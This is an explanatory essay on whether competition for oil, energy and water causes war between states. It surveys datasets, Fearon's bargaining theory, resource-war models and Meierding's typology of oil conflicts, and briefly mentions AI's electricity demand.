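# Does Competition for Energy Cause War Between States, and What Follows for AI?

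## What counts as a war over energy

A war over energy, in the everyday sense, is one that states fight because of oil, gas or another energy source. Scholars disagree about how often such wars have happened, partly because they define the term differently. In *Energy, conflict and war*, Månsson (2014) found no agreed definition of an energy conflict and noted that researchers commonly study only one fuel, most often oil.

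Published estimates differ widely. The Belfer Center policy brief *Oil, Conflict, and U.S. National Interests* links a quarter to a half of interstate wars since 1973 to oil. Meierding (2020), in *Petro-Myths and Petro-Realities*, examined almost a century of fighting and concluded that states have avoided starting wars to obtain oil, with Iraq's 1990 invasion of Kuwait the nearest to an exception. Both findings can be true, because a war can be linked to oil without either side fighting to obtain it.

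The 2003 US invasion of Iraq is a familiar example of the confusion. Vitalis, in *Oilcraft*, recalls the "No Blood for Oil" banners at antiwar marches and the efforts of the Bush administration and its supporters to persuade people that the war was not about oil. *Oil, Blood, and Strategy* (De Soysa, Gartzke and Lie, 2011) quotes two seemingly conflicting remarks. Tony Blair, then the British prime minister, said that if oil had been the issue, it would have been far simpler to cut a deal with Saddam Hussein. Paul Wolfowitz, the US deputy defence secretary, said that Iraq differed from North Korea because it "swims on a sea of oil". Wolfowitz may have meant that the oil was worth taking, or that a government with oil money, unlike North Korea's, could withstand economic pressure. In 2026, the US seizure of Venezuela's president and the US-Israeli attack on Iran revived the debate. Jacobin's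 *The Iraq War Was Not About Oil* (2026) responded to the new interest in oil-based explanations by arguing that the US had invaded Iraq mainly to project power.

Some people now expect AI's demand for electricity to also bring states into conflict, so oil is too narrow a category. Energy inputs are the fuels, electricity and generating equipment that an economy or industry needs to run. Oil is the only one of these with a large literature on war between states.

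### Wars, disputes, dyads and petrostates

Much of the statistical work on war uses data from the Correlates of War Project, which J. David Singer and Melvin Small began. The project defines a war as sustained combat between organised armed forces that causes at least 1,000 battle deaths within twelve months (Sarkees, *The COW Typology of War*). In an interstate war, the regular forces of recognised states fight on both sides. A state counts as a participant if it loses at least 100 people or commits at least 1,000 armed personnel to combat. Battle deaths include soldiers who later die of wounds or of disease in the war zone, but not civilians. Under this definition, a raid that kills a hundred soldiers is not an interstate war, even if it topples a government.

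Most clashes between states fall below that line, and researchers study them as militarized interstate disputes (MIDs). An MID is any threat, display or use of military force by one state against another. The formal definition, from Jones, Bremer and Singer (1996), limits the category to force "short of war", but the MID dataset also includes disputes that grow into wars. Each dispute has a hostility level from one to five, with war at the top. According to the notes to the Correlates of War Project's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)*, several uses of force can together reach the top level even if none is a war on its own.

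The category is therefore very wide. Colgan's *Petro-Aggression* includes both Venezuela's 2008 mobilisation against Colombia and Iraq's 1980 invasion of Iran among the conflicts that oil exporters instigated. The first crisis passed without a battle, while the second began an eight-year war that killed hundreds of thousands of people. A researcher who counts the onsets of disputes records one for each. Small cases also far outnumber large ones. Jones and colleagues listed more than 2,000 disputes for 1816–1992, while the project's list of interstate wars has ninety-five entries for 1816–2007. Even for this shorter list, Stam, Reiter and Horowitz (2014) judged in *A Revised Look at Interstate Wars, 1816–2007* that more than 30 percent of the entries need a correction on some key point, such as who started the war or whether there was a war at all.

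A dyad is a pair of states, and most statistical studies of war compare dyads year by year. Iraq and Kuwait in 1989 are one observation, and Iraq and Kuwait in 1990 are another. Researchers then ask what distinguishes the pairs and years with fighting from the rest. A dispute with many participants counts as several dyadic disputes, so for 1993–2001 the Correlates of War Project lists roughly 300 disputes but over 500 dyadic ones. When researchers need to know which state acted against the other, they use directed dyads, in which Iraq against Kuwait and Kuwait against Iraq are separate observations.

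A petrostate is a state whose net oil exports are worth at least 10 percent of its GDP. *Oil and Revolutionary Governments* (Colgan 2010) applies this threshold year by year, so a country can become a petrostate when it finds oil and stop being one when its wells run dry. Thirty-three states qualified for at least one year between 1945 and 2001. A large producer does not qualify if its exports are small relative to its economy. De Soysa and colleagues instead counted a state as an oil exporter if oil brought in a third of its export revenue.

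Their study also shows why a finding about disputes may not hold for wars. They used about 800,000 yearly observations of directed dyads (a possible initiator paired with a possible target) from the decades after 1945 to test whether oil exporters were more likely than other states to start conflicts. Exporters were more likely to start disputes when disputes of every kind were counted. The same method detected no difference for disputes with at least one battlefield death or for wars. Wars are so rare that this test could miss a modest effect, so the result does not prove that exporters start no more wars than other states.

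### Four roles for energy

A state can go to war to seize oil fields and use or sell what they produce. This is what most people mean by an oil war, and Colgan calls it petro-competition.

A war over energy can also be about a supply that a state fears losing. The attacker is reacting to another state's embargo, blockade or export ban, or to the expectation of one, and may have no interest in oil revenue. The standard example is Japan's decision for war in 1941, after the United States had cut off its oil. *Interstate resource conflicts*, a London School of Economics thesis, separates scarcity at home from the lure of rich deposits abroad, because the two work through different mechanisms, and concludes that the threat of scarcity is more strongly connected with conflict. Such pressure need not lead to fighting. In AlphaGalileo's *Oil is rarely the cause of war*, the energy researcher Claes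 cites the 1973 oil embargo, which was meant to turn the United States away from Israel, as a case of oil used as a political weapon and not as a reason for war.

Oil income can also pay for a war fought for reasons unrelated to oil. A leader can use it to buy weapons and to buy off or repress opponents at home who might otherwise punish a failed war. Colgan points out that Saddam Hussein took Iraq into two costly wars, gained nothing significant, and stayed in office.

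Finally, energy may be present in a conflict without causing it. Lawfare published a count of clashes over territory with known or suspected oil and gas, which ranges from Turkish jets entering Greek airspace to both world wars. Oil and gas can't plausibly explain all of them. Meierding distinguishes between fighting for resources and merely fighting in places that have them.

Colgan had earlier divided the literature on "resource wars" differently, because writers kept conflating three ideas. Resource conflict is violence within a state that an abundance or shortage of resources causes or worsens. Resource competition is conflict between states over scarce resources, whether they fight to gain them or because they fear losing them. Resource-backed aggression is conflict started by a state with a large income from resource exports. If states fight to get oil, the countries that have it should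 mostly be victims, but if oil income feeds aggression, they should often be the attackers.

Wars do not always fit one heading. Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 has several explanations, which could all be true. The most familiar is that oil was the prize, and Colgan accepts that Kuwait's oil fields were plausibly an incentive. Colgan also suggests that the invasion may have been as much about Iraq's oil as about Kuwait's, since Iraqi oil income had freed Saddam from domestic restraint. Meierding stresses desperation, arguing that Iraq's leaders believed their survival was under threat and that they had run out of other ways to raise oil revenue, and that they also worried about how little coastline Iraq had on the Persian Gulf.

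### What it takes to call energy a cause

Energy caused a war only if the war would not have broken out without the energy motive, with everything else unchanged. Energy may still explain where the armies went in a war that would have broken out anyway. In the Second World War, for example, Germany advanced towards the Caucasus oil fields to get oil, but it had started the war for other reasons. Meierding calls such operations oil campaigns and distinguishes them from wars that begin over oil.

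A definition that counts a war as being over energy only if energy was the sole motive is too strict. Few wars have only one motive, and one motive among several can still be necessary for the war to happen. Meierding reports that oil was never the sole motive in any of the conflicts where states did try to take it, but for this reason the finding is weaker evidence against oil wars than it sounds.

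A standard for calling a war an energy war can also require too little. Kuwait's oil fields tempted Iraq in 1990, but, as Colgan observes, any large oil field tempts any country strong enough to seize it. The fields had been there for decades, so their presence alone cannot explain why Iraq invaded in 1990. A good explanation has to include something that changed.

Historians can also go wrong by imagining away the oil itself rather than the desire for it. If the United States had not wanted oil in 2003, it may well have invaded Iraq anyway, as Jacobin maintains. If Iraq had never had oil, there would have been no oil-funded Iraqi army, probably no invasion of Kuwait, and perhaps no American force in the Gulf to begin with. That second comparison makes oil a cause of almost everything that has happened in the region, which tells us very little about any one war. It is more useful to vary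 the motive, except when the claim is about oil income, where the right comparison is with a similar government that lacks the money.

### Why a list of oil wars proves little

Researchers can't observe whether Iraq would have invaded Kuwait in 1990 if oil had not been at stake, so they rely on records of what leaders wanted and feared, and on comparisons across many cases. Those comparisons are misleading if they include only wars and leave out disputes over energy that stayed peaceful.

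The Belfer Center figure of a quarter to a half is a share of wars, and on its own it cannot show whether oil makes war more likely. Suppose that 200 pairs of neighbouring states have oil near their border and 200 pairs do not, and that over some decades ten wars break out in each group. Half of the wars would be between states with oil near their border, but oil would have made no difference, because one pair in twenty went to war in both groups. To judge whether oil makes war more likely, one would also need to know how many pairs of states had oil at stake and stayed at peace.

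Colgan finds that most arguments for resource competition suffer from selection on the dependent variable, the mistake of choosing cases by the outcome one is trying to explain. Supporters point only to wars in regions with some oil production. Saudi Arabia, Indonesia and Nigeria have exported oil for decades with relatively peaceful foreign relations, and a theory that oil attracts war has to account for them too.

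Comparing wars with peace also has a weakness. De Soysa and colleagues argue that powerful importers protect oil exporters because so much depends on the oil. If they are right, attacks on exporters may be rare, even if other states want their oil, because would-be attackers expect to have to fight the United States, as Iraq did in 1991. The record is good evidence of how often states fight for oil under present arrangements, but weaker evidence of what they would do without that protection.

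Findings about civil wars do not carry over to wars between states. Colgan cites substantial research finding that petrostates have more civil wars than other states, though some scholars disagree. Oil can finance rebels, raise the value of winning, and corrupt the institutions that might have kept the peace. But a rebel group that extorts money from an oil company often already holds the territory, whereas a government that wants a neighbour's oil has to invade, control a hostile population, withstand the reaction of other states and find investors for the conquered field. Meierding notes that these obstacles apply unevenly, if at all, to other kinds of oil-related violence. A government can also buy the oil instead of seizing it.

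The line between civil and interstate wars is not perfectly sharp. Sarkees classifies wars by who does most of the fighting, so a war can change category partway through. The Vietnam War, for example, began as a civil war in 1960 and became an interstate war in 1965, when the United States started bombing the North. Foreign states have also joined civil wars in oil producers such as Angola and Libya. Colgan treats oil's role in drawing them in as a separate question that still needs study.

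## Why scarcity alone does not explain war

Most predictions of wars over energy rely on scarcity: demand grows, supply is finite, and a few countries hold much of what is left, so states will eventually fight over it. Scarcity explains why a state would want more of a resource, but not why it would go to war for it instead of making a deal, when war is such an expensive way to settle a dispute.

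### The scarcity argument

*Resource Wars* (Klare, 2001) gave the best-known version of the scarcity argument. Over the twentieth century the world's population had grown from about 1.5 billion to 6 billion, and the use of water, oil and minerals was growing two or three times as fast as population. Industry was spreading to China, India, Brazil and Mexico. Klare expected energy demand in developing Asia to more than double within twenty-five years, and easily available oil to start running out by the middle of this century. European empires had responded to such limits by conquering other continents, but by 2001 hardly any unexploited regions remained. According to Publishers Weekly's review, Klare also argued that many of the deposits lie in unstable states and that neighbouring states often claim the same ones.

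Klare did not think that shortages lead straight to war. He expected higher prices to bring costlier supplies onto the market, such as oil from Siberia or the deep ocean, and some states that share a river to cooperate because each would get a more secure supply. He worried most about securitisation, not "scarcity per se". Securitisation happens when governments come to see a resource as vital to national security and therefore as something they may legitimately fight for. The clearest example was the Carter Doctrine of January 1980, in which US president Jimmy Carter declared that the United States would use any means necessary, including military force, to protect the flow of oil from the Persian Gulf. Later presidents cited the same principle to justify protecting Kuwaiti tankers, fighting Iraq in 1991 and building up American forces in the Gulf.

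*Environmental Scarcities and Violent Conflict* (Homer-Dixon, 1994) reports on a three-year project in which thirty researchers from ten countries looked for links between scarcity and violence. Homer-Dixon defines scarcity broadly, so a resource can become scarce because it shrinks, because more people have to share it, or because a powerful group takes most of it. The team deliberately picked cases in which scarcity seemed to have led to conflict, which normally makes a link look stronger than it is. Even so, it found "little empirical support" for the idea that shortages of renewable resources, such as cropland and forests, cause wars between states. Scarcity contributed mostly to violence inside poor countries.

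Homer-Dixon thought that states were more likely to fight over oil and minerals than over renewable resources. Oil or minerals were at issue in ten of the twelve twentieth-century resource conflicts that Arthur Westing listed. The other two were the 1969 Soccer War between El Salvador and Honduras, which had more to do with migration, and the Cod War of 1972–73 between Britain and Iceland, which involved very little violence. Homer-Dixon suggested two reasons for the difference. Governments can quickly turn oil, coal and ores into military power, whereas captured cropland adds to their power slowly and uncertainly. The countries that depend most on renewable resources also tend to be poor, which makes them less able to attack others. Westing's list leaves out cases where competition for resources stayed peaceful, but Homer-Dixon's reasons still suggest that the scarcity argument is strongest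 for resources that a state can seize and use to strengthen itself.

### Why a deal should beat a war

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that because war is costly for both sides, both would have been better off agreeing beforehand to whatever settlement it leads to. A good explanation of a war therefore has to show why the two sides did not find a deal that both preferred, and not just that a state expected to gain from fighting.

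Suppose states A and B both claim an oil field worth 100. If they fight, A wins the whole field with probability 0.6, and the war costs each side 15. War is worth 45 to A (60 − 15) and 25 to B (40 − 15). A prefers any peaceful split that gives it more than 45 to war. B prefers any split that gives it more than 25, which leaves A less than 75. Both states therefore do better than war under any split that gives A between 45 and 75, an interval Fearon calls the bargaining range.

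Now suppose oil becomes scarcer and the field's value doubles to 200. War is worth 105 to A and 65 to B, so the bargaining range runs from 105 to 135. Both ends have moved up, but the range is still 30 wide. In general, if the field is worth V, A's chance of winning is p, and war costs the two sides a and b, the range runs from pV − a to pV + b, so its width is a + b whatever the field is worth. A more valuable field makes fighting more attractive, but it also gives the two sides more to share.

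Scarcity can still cause a dispute. If A and B had been sharing the field equally, A's half was worth 50, which A preferred to war. Once the field's value doubles, A's half is worth 100, but A would rather fight than keep the old split. B would rather give A a slightly larger share than fight, so a new deal is possible, but they have to negotiate it. They also have less room for error, because the range of splits that both prefer to war has shrunk from 30 percent of the field to 15 percent.

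This reasoning treats each state as a single decision-maker. A ruler who pockets the oil revenue while soldiers and taxpayers bear the losses from fighting may suffer little personally, which narrows the range. Fearon considered such cases very important in practice but set them aside to ask how war could happen even between states that weigh all of those losses.

### What can close the range

War can happen when the two sides disagree about who would win. Suppose that A and B each believe they have a 60 percent chance of winning, and that war would cost each of them 15. When the field is worth 100, each demands at least 45. The demands add up to 90, so a deal is still possible. When the field is worth 200, each demands at least 105. The demands add up to 210, which is more than there is to share, so the same overconfidence is now enough to cause a war. In this example, scarcity leads to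 war only in combination with a disagreement about strength.

Leaders could in principle resolve such a disagreement by comparing what they know, but each side has reasons to bluff or keep secrets. Fearon's example is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan knew much more than Russia about both armies, but explaining how it planned to win would have lost it part of its advantage, and the Russians had no reason to believe mere claims about the quality of Japanese troops. States that need a resource have a similar incentive to exaggerate how far they would go to get it.

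Deals can also fail because one side can't trust the other to keep them, which Fearon calls a commitment problem. Suppose the field yields 100 now and 300 later, and B is growing stronger so fast that A's chance of winning a war will fall from 0.6 to 0.2 if it waits. Whoever wins keeps the field for good, and war still costs each side 15. If A fights now, it can expect 225 (0.6 times 400, minus 15). If A keeps the peace, it can get at most 100 now. Later, B could expect 225 from a war (0.8 times 300, minus 15), so it would leave A no more than 75. Peace is therefore worth at most 175 to A, less than the 225 it expects from war, so A attacks.

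Both sides would have preferred a deal. War now is worth only 145 to B, so B would willingly promise A 240 of the 400 and keep 160. But even if B handed over the whole of the first 100, it would still owe A 140 later, when it would be strong enough to give A only 75. A knows this, so it does not believe the promise. As Fearon points out, the declining state in this case attacks because it fears the terms it will have to accept in peacetime, not because it fears an invasion.

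In this example, neither the growing value of the field nor the shift in power would cause a war on its own. If the field yielded only 100 later, war now would be worth 105 to A, and peace could be worth up to 135. If the field's value grew but A's chance of winning stayed at 0.6, war would be worth 225 to A, and peace could be worth up to 295. Even if A's chance fell to 0.5, peace could still be worth up to 265. Powell (2006) argued that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several explanations for war that scholars had treated separately. Such a shift could come from rearmament, an oil boom or a new technology such as advanced AI.

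Sometimes the disputed object itself shifts power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders expected Stalin to use them to press for more, and the two countries went to war. An oil field could have the same effect if its revenue paid for a larger army. Fearon interprets the 1991 war over Kuwait similarly. With control of enough oil, Iraq could have gained a great deal of leverage over countries that needed to buy it, even though it was not going to invade the United States. However, Fearon found that this kind of commitment problem leads to war only under restrictive conditions. States can avoid war if they can hand over territory in small pieces, so that no single transfer changes the military odds very much.

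Oil is a poor example of the indivisible prizes that people often say states fight over, since states can share the barrels or the revenue, or one state can buy out the other. Fearon doubts that many disputes are truly indivisible. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war. The obstacle is usually domestic politics, because nationalism has made it much harder for leaders to trade territory. Powell showed that a bargaining range exists even when the states can't divide the prize. They could, for example, draw lots, with A having a 0.6 chance of getting the whole field. That would be worth 60 to A and 40 to B, so both would do better than in a war. But the loser would then be tempted to fight anyway, so an indivisible prize also leads to a commitment problem.

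### When a shrinking resource becomes more valuable

These examples took the value of the field as given. *A Dynamic Theory of Resource Wars* (Acemoglu, Golosov and colleagues, 2012) studies how the incentive to fight changes as a resource runs out, and finds that it depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how much buyers cut back when the price rises. If the elasticity is 0.5, halving the supply makes the price four times as high, so total spending on the resource doubles. If the elasticity is 2, halving the supply raises the price by only about 40 percent, and total spending falls by about 30 percent. The paper cites estimates for oil of 0.01 to 0.1 in the short run, and higher but still below 1 in the long run. With demand this inelastic, the total value of the remaining oil rises as it runs out, and so does the incentive to seize it.

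In their model, one country owns the resource and the other buys it. In each period, the buying country decides how heavily to arm and whether to attack. An attack captures part of the remaining stock and destroys the rest, and a better-armed attacker captures more. Neither country can commit to future prices or policies.

If many small companies sell the resource at the market price, each ignores how its own sales make the resource scarcer and an invasion more tempting. A company that expects an invasion will also sell as much as it can before it loses its reserves, which makes the resource scarce sooner and brings the invasion forward. When demand is inelastic and the buyer can capture a large enough share of the stock, war is certain in the model. It comes immediately if companies can extract as fast as they like, and may come later if their capacity is limited. If the buyer can't capture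 that much, peace is permanent in the competitive version of the model with constant elasticity and no limit on extraction.

In the competitive version, the war happens even if it would do infinite harm to the selling country, because nobody on the selling side can bargain. The companies take the market price as given, and their government has no control over what they charge or how much they extract. The result therefore doesn't contradict Fearon, whose argument assumes that the two sides can bargain.

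A government that controls prices and production can slow down extraction and offer the buyer good enough terms to keep the peace. This prevents some wars that would happen under competition, but it can also cause others, because the seller can't credibly promise to keep giving good terms to an unarmed buyer. The buyer therefore arms in every period, and the seller in effect pays for those arms by offering better terms. If this costs too much, the seller may prefer war. In an extension of the model with several buyers, more competition among them leads to more arming for a given amount of the resource per buyer, which fits Klare's concern about the growing number of industrial powers.

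The expense of staying armed can also rule out a peaceful deal. In the original example, the field was worth 100, and going to war over it was worth 45 to A and 25 to B, so a peaceful deal has to give them at least 70 between them. If each has to spend 20 on arms to keep the peace, and a war would make this spending unnecessary, peace leaves only 60 to share, so there is no longer a deal that both prefer to war.

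The buyer could instead lease the fields and run them itself. But Acemoglu and colleagues note that the seller might later nationalise them, so the buyer would still need some arms to protect its lease, though perhaps fewer than for an invasion. This is an example of a hold-up problem. Suppose a buyer has to spend 40 to develop a field that will yield 100, and the host country promises it 60 of the proceeds. Once the buyer has spent the money, the host can offer it only 10, and the buyer will accept because 10 is better than nothing. A buyer that expects this will not invest, and the two sides lose a project with a net value of 60. If the buyer could secure its investment by seizing the field, peace would lose part of its advantage over war. But conquest may not solve the problem, since investors also have reason to avoid occupied territory.

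Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate their theory with the War of the Pacific (1879–84), in which Chile fought Bolivia and Peru over deposits of guano and nitrates. The border between Chile and Bolivia had long been unsettled, but neither government took much interest in it until the deposits became valuable for fertiliser and explosives. British farmers were reluctant to switch to other fertilisers even when prices rose, which suggests that demand was inelastic. Chile and Bolivia agreed in 1866 to share the proceeds from guano and in 1872 to regulate the industry together, but neither agreement prevented the war. The case fits the theory well, but it is a single war chosen as an illustration.

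### Buying, saving and substituting

The prediction of certain war also depends on the resource having no substitute. In the model, the price rises without limit as the supply runs out. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that they would have to modify their main results if the buyer could switch to nuclear power, coal or green technologies. A substitute caps the price. A country that can replace a barrel of oil for $150 has no reason to pay more than that for the oil. Once the price reaches this cap, a smaller remaining stock is worth less in total, and the incentive to seize it stops growing.

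Buying oil is usually easier than seizing it. De Soysa and colleagues argue that powerful importers compare the cost of buying oil with the cost of taking it, and that letting local governments run oil-rich regions seems cheaper than occupying them. They accept that this could change if oil became expensive enough. A conqueror would still have to pay for drilling and transport, so conquest would save it only the difference between the price of oil and the cost of producing it, minus the costs of the war and the occupation.

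Meierding notes in *Petro-Myths and Petro-Realities* that countries refrained from wars to grab oil both when it cost less than $10 a barrel and when it cost more than $145. Even Iraq's invasion of Kuwait followed a period of low prices, so a global shortage of oil can't explain it. But importers can rely on buying oil only while someone is willing to sell it to them, and an embargo can prevent that.

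Homer-Dixon described two ways a country can adapt to scarcity. It can use its own resources more carefully, for example by letting prices rise so that people conserve and look for substitutes, or it can make other goods and trade them for the resources it lacks. Both require working markets, research centres and capable governments, which poor countries often lack and which scarcity can weaken further. This helps to explain why Homer-Dixon expected scarcity to cause violence mainly within poor countries. Rich countries are better able to fight a distant war for resources, but they can also more easily buy or replace what they need.

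### The evidence from water

If scarcity of something vital were enough to cause war, states should have fought wars over water. People need it constantly and have no substitute for it, and many rivers cross borders, so upstream countries can reduce their neighbours' supply. But Aaron Wolf's *Conflict and Cooperation along International Waterways* (1998) found no wars over water between 1918 and 1994, only seven minor skirmishes. States signed 145 treaties about water in the same period.

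Later counts differ in detail but support the same conclusion. Researchers at Oregon State University collected reports of every interaction between states that was driven by water. Water Politics' *International Cooperation Over Water Outweighs Conflict* reports from their data that 44 disputes involved violence between 1948 and 2008. Thirty of those were between Israel and one of its neighbours, which had many other reasons to fight each other. Turgul (2024) also reports that water has not been the reason for any modern war between states, but cites Wolf's later work for this, so it is not an independent finding.

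Some water agreements have survived wars. The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, reports that Cambodia, Laos, Thailand and Vietnam used the Mekong Committee to exchange data on their shared river throughout the Vietnam War. Israel and Jordan held secret talks about managing the Jordan River from 1953, although they were officially at war until 1994.

Dams are a harder test, because they can quickly give an upstream country more control over a river. Homer-Dixon argued that conflict is most likely when a downstream country depends heavily on a river and is stronger than its upstream neighbours, as Egypt was with Ethiopia. In 1980 Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, said that if Ethiopia blocked Egypt's right to the Nile, "there will be no alternative for us but to use force". Ethiopia began filling the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam on the Blue Nile in 2020 and inaugurated it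 in 2025, without a binding agreement with Egypt on how to operate it. Egypt had the kind of commitment problem that can lead to a preventive attack, since its position would be weaker once the dam was full. It protested repeatedly but did not attack the dam while Ethiopia was filling it. This is only one case, but Homer-Dixon had identified it in advance as dangerous.

Other recent disputes are less reassuring. In April 2021 a quarrel over a water intake on the disputed border between Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan grew into fighting that killed dozens of people. In April 2025, after gunmen killed tourists in Kashmir, India suspended its Indus Waters Treaty with Pakistan. The treaty had survived earlier wars between the two countries, which fought again for four days in May. The killings, not a shortage of water, set off that crisis, but India's decision removed some of the protection the treaty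 had given Pakistan.

Wolf's result also depends on what counts as a war over water. Acemoglu and colleagues, following Westing, describe the struggle for the Jordan and other rivers as an important cause of the 1967 Six-Day War, but Wolf does not count it as a water war. Both could be right if water was a motive for the war but not a necessary one.

States can also use force over water without going to war. South Africa tried for thirty years to get Lesotho to agree to a scheme to divert water from Lesotho's mountains. In 1986 it gave decisive support to a coup in Lesotho, and within months the new government agreed to the project. South Africa said it acted because Lesotho was sheltering African National Congress guerrillas, but Homer-Dixon thought water was probably also a motive. In the Senegal River valley, plans for new dams had driven up the value of land, and Mauritania's elite had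 rewritten the law to take that land from black farmers. Senegal and Mauritania nearly went to war in 1989 after killings in the valley, and several hundred people died in the two countries. The Association for Asian Studies' *The Mundane Violence of International Water Conflicts* notes that cross-border rivers turn ordinary water management into an international problem, sometimes between states that already have tense relations, such as China and Vietnam.

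Water is good evidence against the idea that states will fight over anything they badly need, but it is weaker evidence that they will not fight over oil. A downstream country that wanted to secure a river by force might have to hold the land upstream indefinitely, and the water it gained would be bulky and cheap. Oil is worth far more by volume, and a government that captures a field can sell the oil abroad or use it to fuel its army.

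## Wars to seize oil

The political scientist Emily Meierding searched for cases in which states had seized oil, the resource they would be most likely to take by force. In *The Exaggerated Threat of Oil Wars* (2020), she counts 180 conflicts between 1912 and 2010 over territory that contained, or was believed to contain, oil or natural gas. She concludes that none of them was a classic oil war, meaning a severe conflict that a state starts in order to obtain oil.

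### Five kinds of conflict

Meierding starts her count in 1912 because she thinks that is when petroleum became valuable enough to fight over. She sorts conflicts into five classes by whether the attacker wanted oil, how severe the fighting was, and whether a war was already under way.

| Class | Meaning | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic oil war | A severe conflict that a state starts in order to obtain oil | None | None |
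| Oil gambit | An attack on an oil-producing neighbour by a government that thinks its survival is at stake and has run out of other ways to get oil or oil revenue | One | Iraq's invasion of Kuwait (1990) |
| Oil campaign | An operation to capture oil during a war that began for other reasons | A few | Britain in Mosul (1918), Germany in the Caucasus and Japan in the Dutch East Indies (1941–42) |
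| Oil spat | A brief, mild clash over oil, usually in contested territory | About 20 | Greece and Turkey, China and Vietnam, Guyana and Venezuela |
| Red herring | A conflict in territory with oil or gas that states fought for other reasons | The rest | The Chaco War, the Iran–Iraq War |

The spats, the campaigns and the gambit together make up only about one conflict in eight. The spats were mostly nonfatal, and none grew into a larger conflict. Most were between states already hostile to each other, so even these clashes were rarely about oil alone. Meierding described a more recent example in Good Authority in 2016. In May 2014 China moved an oil rig into waters off the Paracel Islands that Vietnam also claims. Both countries sent naval and fishing vessels, and commentators warned that they might fight, but the confrontation died down.

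The count shows that the presence of oil where a war is fought is poor evidence that the war was fought for oil. Like any list of conflicts, it can't show how much oil raises the risk of war, because it leaves out the places where nobody fought. Including them would probably strengthen Meierding's case, since far more countries could have fought for oil than did.

The judgements about motive are less certain. Other states condemn oil grabs, so a government that wants its neighbour's oil has good reason to hide that motive. Enemies of a government that doesn't want oil have equally good reason to accuse it of wanting it.

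### The Chaco War and the Iran–Iraq War

Bolivia and Paraguay fought the Chaco War from 1932 to 1935 over the dry, thinly populated lowland between them, and nearly 100,000 people died. According to Meierding's article in Good Authority, they fought out of national pride and because both had lost a great deal of territory in the nineteenth century and did not want to lose more. Bolivia, for example, had lost its coastline to Chile in the War of the Pacific. Many people have since described the Chaco War as a war for oil, but Meierding writes that both governments knew they were unlikely to find any there, and that the oil explanation appeared only after the war had stalled.

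*Petro-Myths and Petro-Realities* describes who spread the false claim that Bolivia and Paraguay fought the Chaco War over oil. The US senator Huey Long used it to attack the Standard Oil company. The two governments used it to win foreign support, and Bolivian politicians used it against their own president, Daniel Salamanca. Many of these people knew that the claim was false. Ordinary Bolivians eventually came to believe it too, because it explained a catastrophe that otherwise seemed pointless.

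Meierding accepts, though, that a wish to secure routes for transporting oil contributed to the war. Bolivia was landlocked, had oil to the west of the Chaco, and wanted access to the Paraguay River. This does not make the conflict a classic oil war, because Bolivia was not trying to take anyone else's oil, but it shows that wars Meierding calls red herrings can still have an oil-related motive.

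The Iran–Iraq War is a less certain example of a red herring. Meierding argues that when Iraq attacked in 1980 it wanted only the Shatt al-Arab waterway and 130 square miles of disputed land, and that it repeatedly offered to withdraw if Iran conceded them. She thinks Iranian officials tried to discredit Iraq by accusing it of fighting for oil. Goldberg (2016), reviewing an earlier article by Meierding in *Article Review 64*, objects that she dismissed too easily the idea that Iraq also wanted Khuzestan, an oil-rich and largely Arabic-speaking province of Iran. Goldberg cites the military analyst Kenneth Pollack, who argued that Saddam Hussein hoped to capture a significant part of the province but lacked an army capable of it. If Pollack is right, Iraq may have demanded little because it could not take more.

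The political scientist Gregory Gause puts more weight on fear. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Devil Made Him Do It* reports his observation that Iraq went to war only after Iran's new leaders had called for a revolt in Iraq and taken practical steps to bring one about. Fear of a revolt explains the timing better than oil does, but a frightened government can also want its neighbour's oil fields. Reclassifying this war would hardly change the totals, but it would matter a great deal to the claim that oil has never caused a major war, because this was one of the deadliest wars between states since 1945.

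### Four costs of taking oil

Meierding argues that states rarely go to war to seize oil because conquerors face four difficulties that buyers do not. All four are real, but their severity varies greatly from case to case.

Invasion costs are the damage that fighting does to wells, pipelines and refineries. They are smallest when the victim is too weak to resist much. Iraq overran Kuwait in about two days, and the worst damage came seven months later, when retreating Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 wells. A conqueror can therefore capture an oil industry largely intact but still lose it if driven out.

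Occupation costs arise when local people attack the occupiers or sabotage the oil industry. In *Petro-Myths and Petro-Realities*, Meierding argues that these costs help explain why oil did not inspire imperial conquest as gold, spices and iron had. By the time oil became valuable, nationalism had made people much more likely to resist foreign rule. But some oil fields are in deserts or offshore, away from where people live, and these are easier to hold than a city.

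A state that seizes oil risks sanctions, condemnation and military action by other states. The best evidence is Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, after which Iraq faced a trade embargo and then a war against a US-led coalition. The value of the oil made the response stronger. A Cato Institute commentary on the crisis quotes President George H. W. Bush as saying the US deployment was about "access to energy resources", and Secretary of State James Baker as warning that Saddam "could strangle the global economic order". However, a state that nobody can drive out has much less to fear, so the risk of such a response deters Iraq more than it deters the United States.

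Investment costs arise because oil companies are reluctant to put money into a field when they don't know who will own it in ten years. This is the hold-up problem again, with the added risk that the conqueror may be gone before the investment pays off. These costs are high for fields that still need development and much lower for fields already producing. They matter least to a conqueror that wants to cut production to raise the price.

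Goldberg thinks Meierding is probably right that conquest costs too much, but points out that nobody can know whether an oil war would pay without estimating the costs. As a rough example, suppose a captured field produces a million barrels a day, which sell for $60 each and cost $20 to produce. It earns about $14.6 billion a year. If the occupation costs $15 billion a year, the conqueror loses money even if the invasion was free. If the occupation costs only $3 billion a year, the conqueror keeps $11.6 billion and could pay off a $50 billion war in less than five years, provided that production holds up and no other country intervenes. The four costs therefore make most oil grabs unattractive, but a strong state might still seize oil from a weak one with few people near the wells.

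Even if seizing oil would not have been worthwhile, states may have refrained for other reasons. Cases in which leaders considered seizing oil and decided against it are therefore better evidence. After the first energy crisis, the US government under President Gerald Ford considered seizing oil fields in the Middle East. According to Meierding in Good Authority, it decided in 1975 that the costs of aggression were too high. This is only one case, but the costs deterred an attack, as her theory predicts, even though oil was expensive and the United States was militarily far stronger than the countries that had it.

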